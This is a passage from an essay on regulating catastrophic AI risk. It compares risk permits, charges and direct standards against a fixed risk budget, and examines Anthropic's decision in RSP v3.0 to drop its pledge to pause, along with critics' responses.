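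A regulator could avoid estimating costs by issuing a fixed number of risk permits and letting their price adjust. Or it could start with a rough charge and raise it whenever the hazard was too high, as Baumol and Oates proposed for air pollution. But a regulator can measure the sulphur dioxide in a city's air, whereas with either method it would have to rely on assessors' estimates of AI risk.

Risks from different developers can also interact. Suppose an attack is possible only with help from both A's model and B's, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of providing it in a given year. The joint risk is 1 in 10,000. Either developer could eliminate it by withdrawing, so each is responsible for all of it, and their separate contributions add up to twice the total. A regulator could give both the right incentive by charging each for the full risk, although together they would pay twice the value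 of the harm. But the regulator would have to know how the risks interact, whereas a regulator setting a carbon tax can ignore who else is emitting.

A single AI system could also use up the whole budget. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a cap on the existential risk that each leading company may create, with 1 per cent a month as an example. At that rate, one company would use the entire 50-year budget in a month. Tradable permits for AI risk would be dangerous because one developer could buy enough to run a very risky system.

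The best reply is to use direct standards instead of a price. A carbon price is valuable because it coordinates millions of emitters whose costs the government does not know. That advantage is much smaller with a handful of AI developers. In the example, equal limits for A and B cost only 6 per cent more than the cheapest division. A regulator could also set standards for things it can observe, such as protection against theft or the share of computing power that goes to safety research, for which the AI Futures Project gives 25 per cent as an example.

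These standards set what developers do without limiting how much risk remains. In Gan's model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research early in development reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement, but the result shows that a demanding standard could still leave the risk far above the budget.

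An AI risk budget has no equivalent of removing carbon later, because a hazard rate cannot be negative. If developers use up the 50-year budget of 1 per cent in ten years, no later improvement can restore it. The regulator can set yearly limits and ban developers from borrowing against later years. It could also keep part of the budget in reserve in case a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

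### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anyone who sets a standard has to decide what happens if meeting it becomes very expensive, as Bishop did with his clause on unacceptable costs. The AI company Anthropic faced a similar decision about a standard it had set for itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

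The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, it would still delay its own until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. That promise lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided there is strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can contain the risk.

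Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

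Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded AI companies' safety pledges are worthless. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

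Anthropic's argument differs from Bishop's clause because Anthropic claims that a pause might fail to reduce risk, not just that it would cost too much. In the two-developer example, a pause by A removes a hazard of 0.00005, but B may then take over A's customers and cut corners to grow faster. If this raises B's hazard by more than 0.00005, the pause makes the world less safe, and if it raises it by less, the pause still helps. Anthropic did not estimate this effect in the policy, and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its argument is a good reason to want a limit that binds every developer, but a weaker reason to drop the pledge before the problem appeared.

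The critics' strongest point is that Anthropic judged the cost of its own restraint, whereas Bishop left it to the public to judge when a cost was unacceptable. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. A government that adopted a risk limit could give a third party the power to relax it, and specify in advance what evidence a developer would have to provide.
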